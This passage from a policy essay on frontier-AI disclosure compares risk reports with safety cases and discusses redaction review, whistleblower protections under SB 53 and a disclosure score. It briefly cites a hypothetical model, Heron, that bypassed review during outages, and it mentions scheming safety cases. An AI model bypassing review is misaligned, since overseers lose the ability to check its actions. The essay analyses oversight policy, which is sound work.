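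Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but argues that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that exposing a bad one would not persuade anybody to stop a release. It thinks compelling evidence of danger is more likely to do that, and that employees are more likely to find such evidence if they are writing a risk report.

The documents published so far give each side some support. Anthropic's February risk report counted a missing survey answer in the company's favour, so the label "risk report" did not prevent one-sided reporting. DeepMind's scheming safety case already included about half of the defeaters its reviewers later listed. A commenter on Redwood's post doubted that a change of name would make researchers write more about extreme dangers, and these two examples suggest the doubt was reasonable.

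Anthropic's later reports are better evidence for Redwood's argument. In September the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". If it had been defending a safety case whose top claim was that the risk was very low, raising the estimate would have meant that the case had failed, so the company would have had a strong reason not to admit the change. But supporters of safety cases could cite the same example, because Anthropic released the models even though the estimate had risen.

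The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens after publication. The burden of proof matters most when somebody can refuse permission, as a nuclear regulator can. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official block a release because the evidence for safety is weak. Until somebody has that power, the public will probably learn more from a risk report than from a safety case, because a failed safety case has no automatic consequence and a successful one may show only that the company argues well.

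Developers could also combine the two. Redwood Research suggests that a risk report might contain a safety case along with criticism of it, and that developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. The first part of a report on Heron would list the outage, the test results and the engineers' doubts, and the second would argue that the company should use Heron anyway. Reviewers could then attack the argument without making the company regret having listed the evidence.

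### Matching the remedy to the chill

No single measure deals with every way in which a developer can disclose less.

| Measure | Form of chill it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory report at release | Missing and late documents | Vague claims | Staff time, and more cautious lawyers |
| Controlled access | Heavy redaction and tighter control of reviewers | Weak public claims | Security, and reviewers' time |
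| Protection for candour | Claims that hide known faults | Faults the company never looked for | Some mistakes go unpunished |
| Public scores | Silence and vagueness | Developers whose customers ignore the score | Scorers' time, and gaming |

#### Controlled access

Under Redwood Research's plan, a company would publish a policy on what it may redact. Named outsiders with no financial ties to it would read the full report, check whether the redactions followed the policy, and tell the public whether key evidence was missing. Checking for missing evidence matters because a policy can allow too much redaction.

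Redwood admits this would be fairly expensive and complicated, so it is open to requiring the full version only once AI can, for example, make research on better algorithms 1.5 times as fast. It still wants companies to start practising now. It also warns that employees may share less with one another if an outsider who might report bad news is in the room, which would leave the company knowing less about its own risks.

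Officials can also serve as trusted readers of confidential safety reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More experts could then look for patterns across companies, but the public still wouldn't see the reports. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals, which tell outsiders little about any particular company.

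#### Protection for candid reporting

SB 53 protects some employees from punishment for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge deciding whether to halt the punishment must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees".

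The whistleblower protections in California's new AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer who noticed that Heron bypassed review during outages might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of lawbreaking. The new law's protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside reviewers.

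Companies also need some protection if they are to admit faults. The good-faith exception helps a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, but does little for one that discovers it has published something it should have known was false. A state could waive the fine if the company corrected the statement publicly before anyone else exposed it. As in aviation reporting, the waiver should exclude deliberate deception and serious accidents. Some careless companies would escape punishment, but that seems acceptable because the public would learn about faults that the companies could otherwise have hidden.

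Such a waiver would not stop customers from leaving or the Federal Trade Commission from investigating. A company that feared these more than a $1 million fine would still have reason to keep quiet.

#### Scores that count silence as worse than a flawed report

Critics can accidentally reward silence by counting faults. If reviewers find four serious faults in Heron's safety case and none in the safety case that a rival never published, a careless ranking puts the rival first. A better score would ask every developer the same ten questions and mark each answer like this:

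| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0 |
| A claim that readers cannot check | 1 |
| Evidence that readers can check, with a serious fault | 2 |
| Evidence that readers can check, without a serious fault | 3 |

Heron's makers score 26 (6 × 3 + 4 × 2) if they give checkable evidence on all ten questions and reviewers find serious faults in four answers. A developer that makes ten vague claims scores 10, and one that publishes nothing scores 0. Honest mistakes can never put a developer below a competitor that publishes nothing, but fabricated evidence should, because it is worse than no evidence.

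Scorers have to decide how many points to give a vague answer. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of biological risk but could not tell from them whether the model o1-preview met the company's own definition of high risk. One point seems about right for this disclosure, because the analyst learned which tests OpenAI had used and therefore what to ask for next.

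The questions must stay the same for every developer, or companies will answer only the easy ones. Scorers also need to keep disclosure separate from safety, because a company that proved its model was dangerous could earn all 30 points. Publishing a safety verdict beside the score would keep readers from confusing the two, but would take much more work and expert judgement.

A score affects developers only if somebody acts on it. For example, a government department could refuse to buy AI systems from any company that scores below 15 points. This would exclude both the silent developer and the vague one. The threshold would have to apply to the disclosure score alone at first, because a company that expected to lose the contract for admitting a fault would have a new reason to hide it.
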